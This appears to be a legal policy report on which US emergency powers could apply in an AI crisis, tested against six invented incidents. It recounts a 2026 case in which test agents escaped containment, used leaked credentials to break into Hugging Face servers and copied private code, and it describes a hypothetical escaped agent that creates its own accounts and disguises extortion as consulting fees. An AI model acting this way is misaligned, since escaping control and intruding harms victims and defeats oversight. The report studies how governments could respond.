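# Emergency legal authorities governments could invoke in an AI crisis

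## What an emergency power is, and six test incidents

An emergency power is a legal authority that lets an official do something ordinary law would not allow, for a limited time and under a stated condition. Governments use these powers to evacuate towns, ration fuel, close markets and freeze foreign assets. Legislatures wrote almost all current emergency powers for wars, storms, epidemics and financial panics. US emergency law is spread across separate statutes. The United Kingdom has one general statute, the Civil Contingencies Act, and the European Union's main power over AI models is in its AI Act of 2024.

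An AI crisis is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or is about to, faster than a legislature or an ordinary lawsuit could respond. The system might be a chatbot, a trading program or an agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. Whether the older powers would cover such an event became a practical question in July 2026, when agents that the US company OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

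### The parts of a power

Any emergency power has six parts. The trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may use the power. The holder is the official who may use it, and the permitted act is what that official may do. The other three parts are the target (the person, company or property affected), the duration, and some form of review by a court or a legislature.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), for example, lets the President block or regulate transactions involving property or business in which a foreign party has an interest. Its trigger, according to the US Code on govinfo, is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that originates wholly or in substantial part outside the United States. The underlying emergency lasts a year at a time, and both Congress and the courts can review what the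 President does with the power. Even when blocking transactions would be the right response to a crisis, the President could not use IEEPA if the threat arose entirely within the United States.

In an AI crisis, the target of an emergency power is often hard to identify. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) asks whether US officials could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. It separates loss of human control from misuse and ordinary system failure, since the latter two "have owners who can be ordered to act". An agent that nobody controls may have no such owner, or none that officials can find in time.

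The duration and review of emergency powers tend to get attention only after somebody has abused a power, a point the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes about US state governors. Many state statutes define a disaster so broadly that almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property qualifies. A governor who has declared a disaster can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A 1945 Michigan statute let governors prolong an emergency without limit until the state's highest court struck it down during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

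For AI, Cato wants legislatures to set the rules in advance. The law would require objective findings to trigger emergency powers, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, and would list the tools that apply to AI incidents. The legislature would then have to ratify the emergency within something like 14 days. Cato responds to concerns about speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours. That answer works for ratification and expiry, but less well for the independent finding, which someone has to make before the governor can act.

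### Declarations, commands and prohibitions

People use the phrase "emergency powers" for three kinds of measure that do very different things.

Some emergency declarations make aid available. When the President declares a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster-relief statute, the affected state can receive federal money, staff and equipment. The declaration doesn't require private companies to do anything. It could be very useful to a hospital whose computers are down, but it would not switch off the AI system that caused the trouble.

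Other measures are commands, in which an official orders a private party to deliver goods, hand over records or shut down a machine. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct industry for national defense, is the best-known American source of such orders. Most people also picture a command when they imagine a government turning off a rogue model, but US law seems to provide little authority for one. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system quickly, and that if private firms would not act, the realistic way to shut it down would be through the courts.

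Prohibitions forbid a transaction, such as a sale, a payment or an export, and leave the company free to do anything else. IEEPA orders work this way. Although a prohibition is formally milder than a command, it can restrict a company just as severely when the company cannot separate the forbidden dealing from the rest of its business, as happened when the June 2026 export order took two US models offline.

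### The National Emergencies Act

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI is a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that this changed no law. Only the President can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA). No vote followed the speech, and Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* argues that false alarms now could weaken a real declaration later.

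If a President declared an "AI emergency" without naming a statute, the declaration would have about the same legal force as the senator's speech. A declaration under the NEA only activates emergency powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. Under section 1631, nobody may exercise those powers until the President specifies which provisions of law he or his officers will use. He can do that in the declaration or in later executive orders, which he must publish in the Federal Register and send to Congress.

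The NEA does not define an emergency, so declaring one is easy. Meeting the second statute's own conditions is harder. If the President declares an emergency over a dangerous model from a US developer (the company that trains a model and usually runs it for customers) and names IEEPA, he has complied with the NEA but must still show that the threat comes in substantial part from abroad. He also cannot rely on an older emergency, because section 1701(b) of IEEPA requires a new declaration for any new threat.

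Much of the rest of the NEA concerns how emergencies end:

- An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the President, in the ninety days before, publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress.
- Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution. Before an amendment of 1985 a concurrent resolution was enough, and that needs no presidential signature. A joint resolution does need one, so in practice Congress must find a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency that the President wants to keep.
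- When the emergency ends, so do the powers that came with it. An opinion of the Department of Justice (2016) notes three exceptions, which preserve such things as pending proceedings and penalties that people have already incurred.

During an emergency, the President must promptly send significant orders to Congress and report every six months on what the government has spent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, courts can also review whether an emergency measure is lawful, and the usual judicial limits on presidential power still apply.

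Some emergency laws fall outside this system. Section 1651 exempts a handful of federal property and contracting laws from the NEA. The Stafford Act and the main ordering powers of the DPA have their own triggers, so a President can use them without declaring a national emergency.

### Six test incidents

Whether a power fits depends on the facts, so this report tests the powers against the same six invented incidents. The incidents differ in who controls the AI system, where it is, and whether anyone who could stop it is willing to.

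1. A US developer sells access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Evidence builds up that the model gives customers effective help with attacks on water systems. Officials ask for its withdrawal, meaning an end to its supply, and the company disputes the evidence and refuses. Everybody knows who the target is and where to find it. What is unclear is whether any official can make the company comply. State officials in California proposed a shutdown power for cases like this in November 2026, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state has no such power at present.

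2. An agent runs on servers that a US firm leases in a data center, and the firm has lost control of it. The agent has created accounts and passwords of its own and is breaking into other organisations, while the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer of the underlying model licensed out the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and has no means of reaching this copy. Colgan and colleagues work through almost the same case. In their version the agent gets into a few hundred organisations over several weeks, utilities and hospital systems among them, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees.

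3. A foreign developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Criminals inside the United States run copies on their own machines and use them to attack American companies. The developer cannot call the copies back, and a great many law-abiding users hold exactly the same file.

4. Several large funds let AI systems trade for them, and many of those systems rest on the same few models. One afternoon they all react in the same way to a false news report and sell. Prices fall across shares, bonds and futures, and the falls set off more selling. There is no attacker, and each trade taken alone is lawful.

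5. A regional electricity grid is close to failing. In one version, attackers have used AI to get into the operator's control systems. In the other nobody means any harm: a cluster of large data centers that run AI draws more power than the region can supply in a heatwave, or drops off the grid within seconds and leaves it unbalanced.

6. Hospitals in several states depend on the same AI product for patient records and drug orders. It fails after a faulty update, and they start to turn ambulances away. The vendor is cooperative and needs days to repair it. No official has any use for an order to switch the system off, since it is already off. The hospitals need staff, money and working computers, and each governor has authority in only one state.

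### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The second incident, the agent on leased servers, closely resembles a real event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in closed environments that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. By OpenAI's account, from 8 July agents escaped by exploiting a flaw in a software-package service inside the test environment. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and they downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with a commercial version, played a smaller part.

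*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best independent figures for the scale of the attack. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions taken between 9 and 13 July, in a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

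Only private companies acted to stop the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company detected the intruder with its own monitoring, closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. The attack had partly subsided because many of the agents' test runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

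OpenAI was slower. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents misbehaving in the same series of tests, but the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI began to shut the tests down, and on 20 July it worked out that its own agents were probably the intruders. It went public the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report, from people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI had been told.

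*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. A news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office adds that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had received a briefing. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentions a government order in describing its response.

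An emergency order would probably have achieved little. Until 20 July there would have been nobody to send it to. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it did not know whether the intruder ran on a hosted model with its safeguards broken or on an unrestricted open-weight one, so an official reading that notice could not have told the second test incident from the third. A ban on foreign open-weight models would also have hurt the defence. Commercial models had refused to process the attack logs, and Hugging Face did its forensic work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. After 20 July OpenAI was shutting things down on its own initiative, on machines it controlled. The closest parallel to the harder, invented case was a customer's container at the cloud company Modal. The agents took over this container, which belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, on 9 July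 and used it as a launchpad.

The dates also matter for Cato's idea of a trigger that depends on independent findings. Wijk and colleagues first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company knew, and published on 26 August. A governor who had to wait for a report like theirs would have waited five weeks from when the company knew.

Congress's first proposed response also has a trigger problem. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the largest AI systems. Lieu said the federal government needs "clear authority and process" for this, MeriTalk reported. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The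 break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test, so it might not qualify. On 26 November the bill was still in committee.

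## Disaster and cyber-incident declarations that release help and money

Hugging Face repaired its own servers in July 2026, but the victims of a larger AI incident might not be able to recover on their own. Two federal statutes let officials send help after making a declaration. The Stafford Act, which took its present form in 1988, funds the federal response to hurricanes, floods and many more unusual events. The Cyber Response and Recovery Act of 2021 funds similar help for computer systems, with far less money. Neither law gives officials any authority over the company whose AI caused the damage.

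### Emergencies and major disasters

The Stafford Act allows the President to declare a "major disaster" or an "emergency". Title 42 of the U.S. Code defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", that the President determines has done enough damage to warrant major disaster assistance. An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the President determines that states need federal assistance to save lives and protect property and public health, or to lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe.

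The word "natural" is the main obstacle to calling an AI incident a major disaster. The Code's definition covers natural catastrophes, such as hurricanes, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and droughts, and also fires, floods and explosions "regardless of cause". A software failure would therefore have to cause a fire, flood or explosion to qualify. If an AI agent opened a dam's gates and flooded a valley, the flood would qualify, but the definition would not cover an agent wiping the records of every bank in the state, however large the loss.

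The definition of an emergency does not list causes. Its limit is that federal help must "supplement" state and local efforts, so the test is whether people need help, not whether they are in danger. Suppose the developer in the first test incident refuses to withdraw a model that helps attackers get into water systems. The threat could be grave, and because the definition extends to averting a catastrophe, the President would not have to wait for the first attack, just as Presidents regularly declare emergencies before a hurricane lands. But the aid released, such as bottled water and generators, would not stop the model from helping attackers.

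Congress created this distinction in 1988. Before then, both definitions contained the same list of hazards, from hurricanes to explosions, ending with "or other catastrophe". The 1988 amendments removed the list from the definition of an emergency and added the word "natural" to the definition of a major disaster. These changes made it easier to treat a computer failure as an emergency and harder to treat it as a major disaster.

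A major disaster declaration releases more help than an emergency declaration. Under an emergency declaration, the federal government mostly pays for urgent protective work. Under a major disaster declaration, it can also pay for rebuilding public facilities and for a wider range of household losses. *Stafford Act*, training material from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes the assistance for emergencies as "more limited".

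### The request, the exception and the cap

A declaration normally starts with a governor, who must find that the event is beyond what the state and its local governments can handle and must put the state's emergency plan into effect. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the governor's request must describe the efforts and resources the state has committed and specify the type and amount of federal aid it needs. The head of an Indian tribal government can also make a request. FEMA reviews the request and advises the President, who decides. If he approves it, FEMA runs the response, largely by assigning work to other federal agencies and paying them for it.

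Section 5191(b) of the U.S. Code lets the President declare an emergency without a governor's request, but only when the main responsibility for the response rests with the federal government because the emergency involves a subject over which federal authority is "exclusive or preeminent". He should consult the governors of affected states if practicable. This kind of declaration releases only emergency assistance, but a major disaster declaration still requires a request.

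It is unclear whether the federal government has primary responsibility for AI. Congress has not passed a general statute that puts it in charge, and states regulate AI too. The President would have a good argument for federal responsibility if a foreign military had launched an AI attack, since defence is a federal matter, or if the AI had got into federal systems. The argument would be weaker if a hospital software product had failed.

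Section 5193 also caps federal assistance at $5 million for any one emergency. The President can exceed the cap if he finds that people still face an immediate risk and that the help would not otherwise arrive in time, but he must then report to Congress. Presidents go far beyond the cap in large emergencies, so it mainly limits spending on small ones.

The declaration gives the President no new power over private companies. Section 5192 lets him direct federal agencies to use their existing authorities and resources to support state and local work. An agency that lacks the power to order a data center to disconnect a customer does not gain it from the declaration.

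### How Presidents have applied the definitions

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal office building in Oklahoma City. President Clinton declared an emergency the same day under section 5191(b) and a major disaster a week later. The bombing qualified as a major disaster even though it was a crime, because the definition covers explosions regardless of cause.

The blackout of August 2003 is closer to an AI failure. A software bug had stalled an alarm program in an Ohio utility's control room, so the operators did not realise that they were losing power lines. This helped turn a local fault into a regional one, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. President Bush declared emergencies in New York and several other states, even though there had been no attack and the cause was partly a software defect.

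In January 2014 an industrial chemical spilled into the Elk River near Charleston, West Virginia. President Obama declared an emergency on 10 January to provide alternative water supplies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills* (2014). The declaration did not apply to the company that owned the leaking tank. Regulators and courts dealt with the company under other laws.

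Two years later, Michigan's governor asked for a major disaster declaration because lead had leached into Flint's drinking water. State-appointed managers had switched the city to a more corrosive water source, and the state had not made sure the water was treated correctly. President Obama refused the request because a major disaster must be a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion, and he declared an emergency instead. Flint received bottled water, filters and testing kits, at first within the $5 million limit. The governor, who had estimated the need at many times that sum, appealed without success. A state that asked for the same declaration after an AI system harmed its residents would probably get the same answer.

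COVID-19 shows how far a President can stretch the definitions. On 13 March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under section 5191(b), reasoning that only the federal government could coordinate the response to a nationwide pandemic that had come from abroad. He then approved major disaster declarations for every state, although the examples in the Code include no disease. A virus is at least natural, unlike lead pipes or software. Hardly anyone had a reason to sue, because the declarations gave states money they wanted. A generous reading of "emergency" after an AI incident would be just as safe from challenge. Trump's reasoning under section 5191(b) would carry over well to an AI crisis that began overseas and crossed state lines, but less well to one that began in a Californian company's test environment.

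No President appears to have made a Stafford Act declaration over a cyberattack, and there seems to be no public record of a governor requesting one. States have used their own laws instead. Colorado's governor declared an emergency in 2018 after ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, hit the state's transport department. Louisiana's governor did the same in 2019 after attacks on school systems. Those declarations brought in the National Guard and its computer specialists. Either attack would have fitted the federal definition, but the states needed technicians and could get them without FEMA.

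### The Cyber Response and Recovery Act

Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced the Cyber Response and Recovery Act in April 2021, and Congress passed it as part of the infrastructure law that November. *Cyber Response and Recovery Act* (2022), a report of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, mentions the 2021 ransomware attacks on energy infrastructure and food processing. It argues that the government could advise the victims of such attacks but lacked the authority and money to do much more.

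Under the Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a "significant incident". Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines this as one or more related incidents that cause, or are likely to cause, demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The list is so broad that almost any serious incident would qualify. The definition excludes incidents on national security systems and on certain military and intelligence systems. If an escaped AI agent got into both a hospital chain and a classified network, the declaration could cover only the hospitals.

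Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must find that a specific significant incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently, and that other available resources are probably insufficient to deal with it. The word "specific" rules out a declaration about AI risk in general, and probably one based only on a test showing that a new model is good at hacking. The Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, a White House official, and may not delegate the decision.

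A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it as often as necessary. He must publish it within 72 hours without naming any affected person or company. He must also notify Congress at once, but he has to identify the perpetrator only "if known". A declaration could therefore have gone ahead when Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. A fuller report to Congress is due within 180 days, so it may arrive two months after the declaration expires.

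The declaration requires the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the cyber agency within the Department of Homeland Security, to coordinate the technical help that federal agencies give to victims. It also opens the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which CISA can use to analyse malicious software, hunt for intruders and protect networks. CISA can also make grants from the Fund for replacement hardware and software or for contract technicians. Private companies, including for-profit ones, are eligible.

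The government can choose whether to offer help under the Act, and a company can decline CISA's help. The Act's stated purpose is to let the Secretary provide "voluntary assistance", and the Senate committee agreed with the Congressional Budget Office that the bill contained no mandates on the private sector. Another law requires some companies to report cyber incidents, but a declaration under this Act does not add to those duties.

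### Coordination without a declaration

Federal agencies coordinate most of their cyber work without a declaration under either Act. In July 2016 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which divided the federal response to cyber incidents among agencies. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, led on finding and pursuing the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security on helping the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence support. For a significant incident the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, as they did in December 2020 after Russian spies broke into federal networks through software made by SolarWinds.

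Both lead agencies keep teams ready. The *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* describes FBI teams that can deploy within hours and CISA teams that help organisations detect intruders. A declaration would therefore mainly add money. CISA may be short of people by now. GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* reported that the Department of Homeland Security told Congress in 2026 that the agency had lost about a third of its employees. The Act allows the Secretary to sign standby contracts with private incident responders before any declaration, which could make up for some of those losses if he signs them in time.

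### A fund that nobody seems to have used

Congress gave the Fund $20 million a year from 2022 to 2026. The department's Inspector General receives $50,000 of that each year, which leaves $19.95 million.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) approved spending plans for the older instalments on 30 September 2025. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), a public copy of one of these plans, shows $19.95 million of the 2022 money still uncommitted. OMB (2025) gives the same figure for the 2023 instalment, and OpenOMB gives it for 2024. The balances are estimates, but they match the original sums to the dollar. Presumably the Secretary had made no declaration by then, since he may make one only after finding that other resources fall short, and he would be unlikely to find that and then spend nothing.

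No declaration followed the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims. The attack held up payments and prescriptions across the country and cost the company's owner about $3 billion that year, so an AI incident would have to be either very bad or very different to lead to a declaration. The Fund may have been too small to make much difference, since all of it would have covered only about a thirtieth of the owner's costs. The victim was also a large company with insurers and consultants, so a Secretary could reasonably have found that it had enough resources. The money would matter more to a rural hospital or a small town's water utility.

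The balances predate the AI incidents of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face would easily have counted as an incident, since agents copied private code from systems they had no right to enter. The requirement that resources be insufficient would have been harder to meet, because Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion itself.

The Secretary's power to declare an incident was still in force when the U.S. Code's *Title 6, Domestic Security* was last revised on 22 September 2026. The power expires on 15 November 2028, seven years after the infrastructure law. According to the U.S. Code, the money remains available only until 30 September 2028, so for the last six weeks the Secretary could declare an incident but would have nothing to spend on it unless Congress voted new funds.

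### Whether a model failure is an "incident"

The Act takes its definition of "incident" from section 3552 of Title 44, which governs the security of federal computer systems. An event qualifies if it actually or imminently jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also qualifies if it is a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

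An intrusion by an AI agent meets the first part, because the definition refers to an "occurrence" and does not require a human attacker. A customer's use of a model to attack water systems also meets the second part if it breaks the developer's acceptable use policy, as it almost certainly would.

The phrase "without lawful authority" is hard to apply when a product breaks without any intruder. In the hospital incident, the vendor has the hospitals' permission to install the faulty update that makes patient records unavailable. The phrase most naturally describes trespassers, so it probably doesn't cover a vendor that makes an honest mistake.

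A lawyer for the hospitals could answer that the vendor was authorised only to update the software, not to take the records offline. The lawyer could also argue that a long outage might meet the second part of the definition, which covers violations of law, because federal health privacy rules require hospitals to ensure that electronic patient records stay available. But this second argument would turn most serious computer failures in a hospital into security incidents, and to get help, the hospitals would have to suggest that they had broken the law.

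The Senate committee's explanation supports the narrower reading, because it describes the bill as a response to "a serious cyber attack on public or private networks". But it deserves limited weight, because the committee published its report in December 2022, more than a year after the same text became law, and courts tend to discount explanations that come after a vote. The statute's plain words are a stronger reason for doubt.

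On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations. The company's chief executive said the same day that the outage was not a security incident or a cyberattack. None of the Fund's 2024 instalment was spent.

The drafters probably did not consider AI agents that cause damage while using authorised access. Suppose a hospital gives an agent valid credentials for its record system, and the agent deletes thousands of files while trying to tidy them up. The agent had permission to use the system and delete files, but not to carry out this deletion. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a criminal case that raised a related question under a different statute, the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because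 he was entitled to use the database. If the Secretary reasoned the same way, the deletion would fall outside the first part of the definition, and he would have to find a breach of some security policy or procedure.

The Secretary's caution would probably limit declarations more than the courts would, because he makes the determination himself and a company that receives free technical help has no reason to challenge it.

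### The hospital incident

The Stafford Act would be the more promising of the two in the hospital incident. An outage that makes hospitals in several states turn away ambulances threatens lives, and an emergency declaration is available whatever the cause. That declaration would let the federal government send medical staff, equipment and supplies. Each governor would have to request one separately unless the President relied on section 5191(b), which fits a hospital software failure poorly. A major disaster declaration would not be available, for the same reason as in Flint.

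The Stafford Act provides for aid to state and local bodies and to private nonprofit facilities, including medical ones. For-profit hospitals are not included, so they could not claim the money directly and would depend on what their state or a federal agency arranged for them.

An emergency declaration would also help hospitals at no cost to FEMA. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services waive some Medicare and hospital rules, including certain penalties for redirecting emergency patients. These waivers are available only where a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act or the National Emergencies Act overlaps with a public health emergency declared by the Secretary. For hospitals working on paper, they could help more than a delivery of supplies.

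The hospitals would most need working computers, which the Cyber Response and Recovery Act can pay for and the Stafford Act is less suited to provide. Grants for replacement software and contract technicians would come close to meeting that need. But the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund depends on a declaration that the Secretary of Homeland Security may doubt he has the power to make. CISA could still offer advice without one, since the Act doesn't change its ordinary functions.

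### The escaped agent

The escaped agent clearly causes incidents, because it breaks into organisations without permission. The Act allows the Secretary to treat a group of related incidents as one, but someone first has to notice that they are related. In the version that Colgan and colleagues describe, the extortion looks like consulting fees, so each of the few hundred victims may see only its own small problem. A declaration could help, because CISA would then be coordinating the technical work of many agencies and could compare what the victims had found.

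If the 2025 instalment is also intact and nobody has drawn on the others since, the Fund holds just under $100 million. Split among 300 victims, that would be about $330,000 each, enough for several weeks of specialist work at a small utility but not for rebuilding a hospital group's network.

The president could also declare an emergency under the Stafford Act if the agent had damaged enough hospitals and utilities to put people at risk. FEMA could then pay for generators and water while the victims recovered.

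Neither declaration would stop the agent. Either the firm that leases the servers or the data center could probably switch them off, and CISA could tell both companies what it had learned and ask them to act. If the firm refused, perhaps because its own monitoring showed nothing wrong, neither Act would let the Secretary compel it to act. Helping the victims might prolong the problem a little, since an agent that loses access to one organisation can move to another.

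### Adapting the declarations to AI

Few proposals seem to exist for adapting these declarations to AI. The closest is the Cato Institute's plan for state governors. Besides the independent finding and the quick vote in the legislature, it would require a new vote and new evidence each time an emergency is renewed. Legislatures would exclude the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property, from AI emergencies. The plan would also give little weight to a company's internal warning until outsiders had examined it.

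The Cyber Response and Recovery Act meets part of this standard. It lists the permitted measures, limits how long a declaration lasts and has a built-in expiry date. But the Secretary can extend a declaration indefinitely without a vote, and the Act does not require an independent finding, only consultation with the National Cyber Director.

Those omissions seem tolerable. Cato's safeguards exist to prevent abuse of coercive powers, and strict triggers make more sense for powers that can shut a business down than for the Fund, where the worst likely abuse is waste. If the Secretary declared an incident on a mistaken warning, the government might lose a few million dollars. Waiting for an independent report could lead to much larger losses, since victims need technicians in the first days.

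Congress could remove the doubt about failures without an intruder by making a small amendment when it decides whether to extend the Act beyond 2028. The amendment could apply PPD-41's broader definition to the Fund. That definition covers events on a computer network that jeopardise systems or information, whether or not anyone acted without authority. The main objection is cost, because software often fails and vendors might leave the government to pay for failures that their own contracts and insurance should cover. Congress could address this by making the vendor repay the Fund, which already allows help on a reimbursable basis.

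Widening the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster would be harder to justify. Adding "cyber incident" or "AI failure" to the fires, floods and explosions it already lists would open rebuilding money to events whose damage is difficult to measure. The Act's definition of an emergency already covers urgent aid.

Another option, which would be simple to draft, is to add a shutdown power to the existing cyber declaration, so that one decision by the Secretary would both send help and stop the system at fault. But companies accept CISA's help partly because they risk little by asking. If the declaration could also lead to an order against them, a developer that had lost control of an agent might consult its lawyers before contacting the government.

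## "National defense": what the Defense Production Act can compel

Unlike the Stafford Act and the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets officials compel companies to act. Congress passed it in the first months of the Korean War so that the President could get steel, aluminium and weapons from a civilian economy, and it still lets him decide whose orders a company fills first. In February 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. The Act can be invoked for "national defense", a term now so broad that it would cover most serious AI incidents. It is less clear what the President may then order a company to do.

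### How "national defense" widened

Section 4552 of Title 50 defines national defense as programs for military and energy production or construction, military and critical infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and directly related activities. The definition also includes emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" (Justia, *2021 US Code*, 2021). Congress added most of the civilian items after the Cold War: emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

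These additions make the Act much more relevant to an AI crisis. Critical infrastructure means "physical or cyber-based" systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health and safety. It includes water systems, hospital networks and the electricity grid. Title VI of the Stafford Act also covers accidental and man-made hazards, so the requirement that a disaster be "natural", which kept Flint from getting a major disaster declaration, doesn't apply. The President also doesn't have to identify an enemy.

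Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, in The Straits Times, reports that on 22 October 2026 President Trump found petroleum production and refining essential to national defense, which opened the way to federal money for oil projects. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a Cato Institute essay, criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition". Companies rarely sue over subsidies they receive, but one that received an unwelcome order would have good reason to challenge the definition in court.

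### Priorities and allocation

Under the priorities power in Title I of the Act, the President can require a company to perform a contract that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before its other contracts. He can also require any person "he finds to be capable" of the work to accept such a contract. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4511* shows one exception, for employment contracts, so the government can order a software company to do a job but can't order its engineers to stay.

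Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divides authority under the Defense Production Act among departments. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines which civilian programs, other than energy, deserve priority. The Commerce Department runs the priority rating system for most industrial goods and services. NDIA, the defense industry's trade association, says in its guide for companies that Commerce has authorized the Defense Department to rate its own contracts.

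A company that receives a "rated" order must accept it unless the regulations give it a reason to refuse. It must then move the order ahead of unrated work and place rated orders with its own suppliers. The company normally has 10 or 15 working days to answer, depending on the rating, but an order responding to a hazard that has already occurred can require an answer within six hours.

Allocation goes further by letting the President decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get, and on what conditions, as he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. The Commerce Department's regulation provides for three kinds of allocation order, which can require a company to set capacity aside, limit how much of a material it uses, or follow a directive to do or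 stop doing something.

Before the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, section 4511(b) also requires him to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without seriously disrupting normal distribution. Under the executive order, the responsible Secretary makes this finding and the President must approve it.

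Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. For a large AI company, prison for its executives is a more serious threat than the fine, which is trivial. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and violating it carries penalties for contempt. Section 4557 protects a company that obeys an order from liability for the results, including to customers whose work it had to postpone, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

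### Agreements between rivals

The DPA also lets the government organize cooperation between companies, which may suit an AI crisis better than compulsion. Section 4558 allows the President to bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement" if he finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense against antitrust claims. The official sponsoring the agreement must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work.

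Developers and cloud companies could use a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act to agree to refuse service to accounts that an escaped agent had created, or to suspend several models with the same dangerous flaw. Without the antitrust protection that comes with it, a joint decision by rivals to withdraw products could look like a cartel. Companies have less need for such an agreement to share threat data, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already contains an antitrust exemption for that.

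The main weakness of such agreements is that they are slow to set up. The one FEMA approved for distributing medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic took effect only in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. Officials would need to have an AI agreement ready before a crisis. Even then, it would not bind a developer that declined to join.

### What is in force

Title I is temporary. Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025, revived it until 30 January 2026, and then, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records, extended it to 30 September. A stopgap spending law that the President signed on 2 September 2026 extended it again, to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026).

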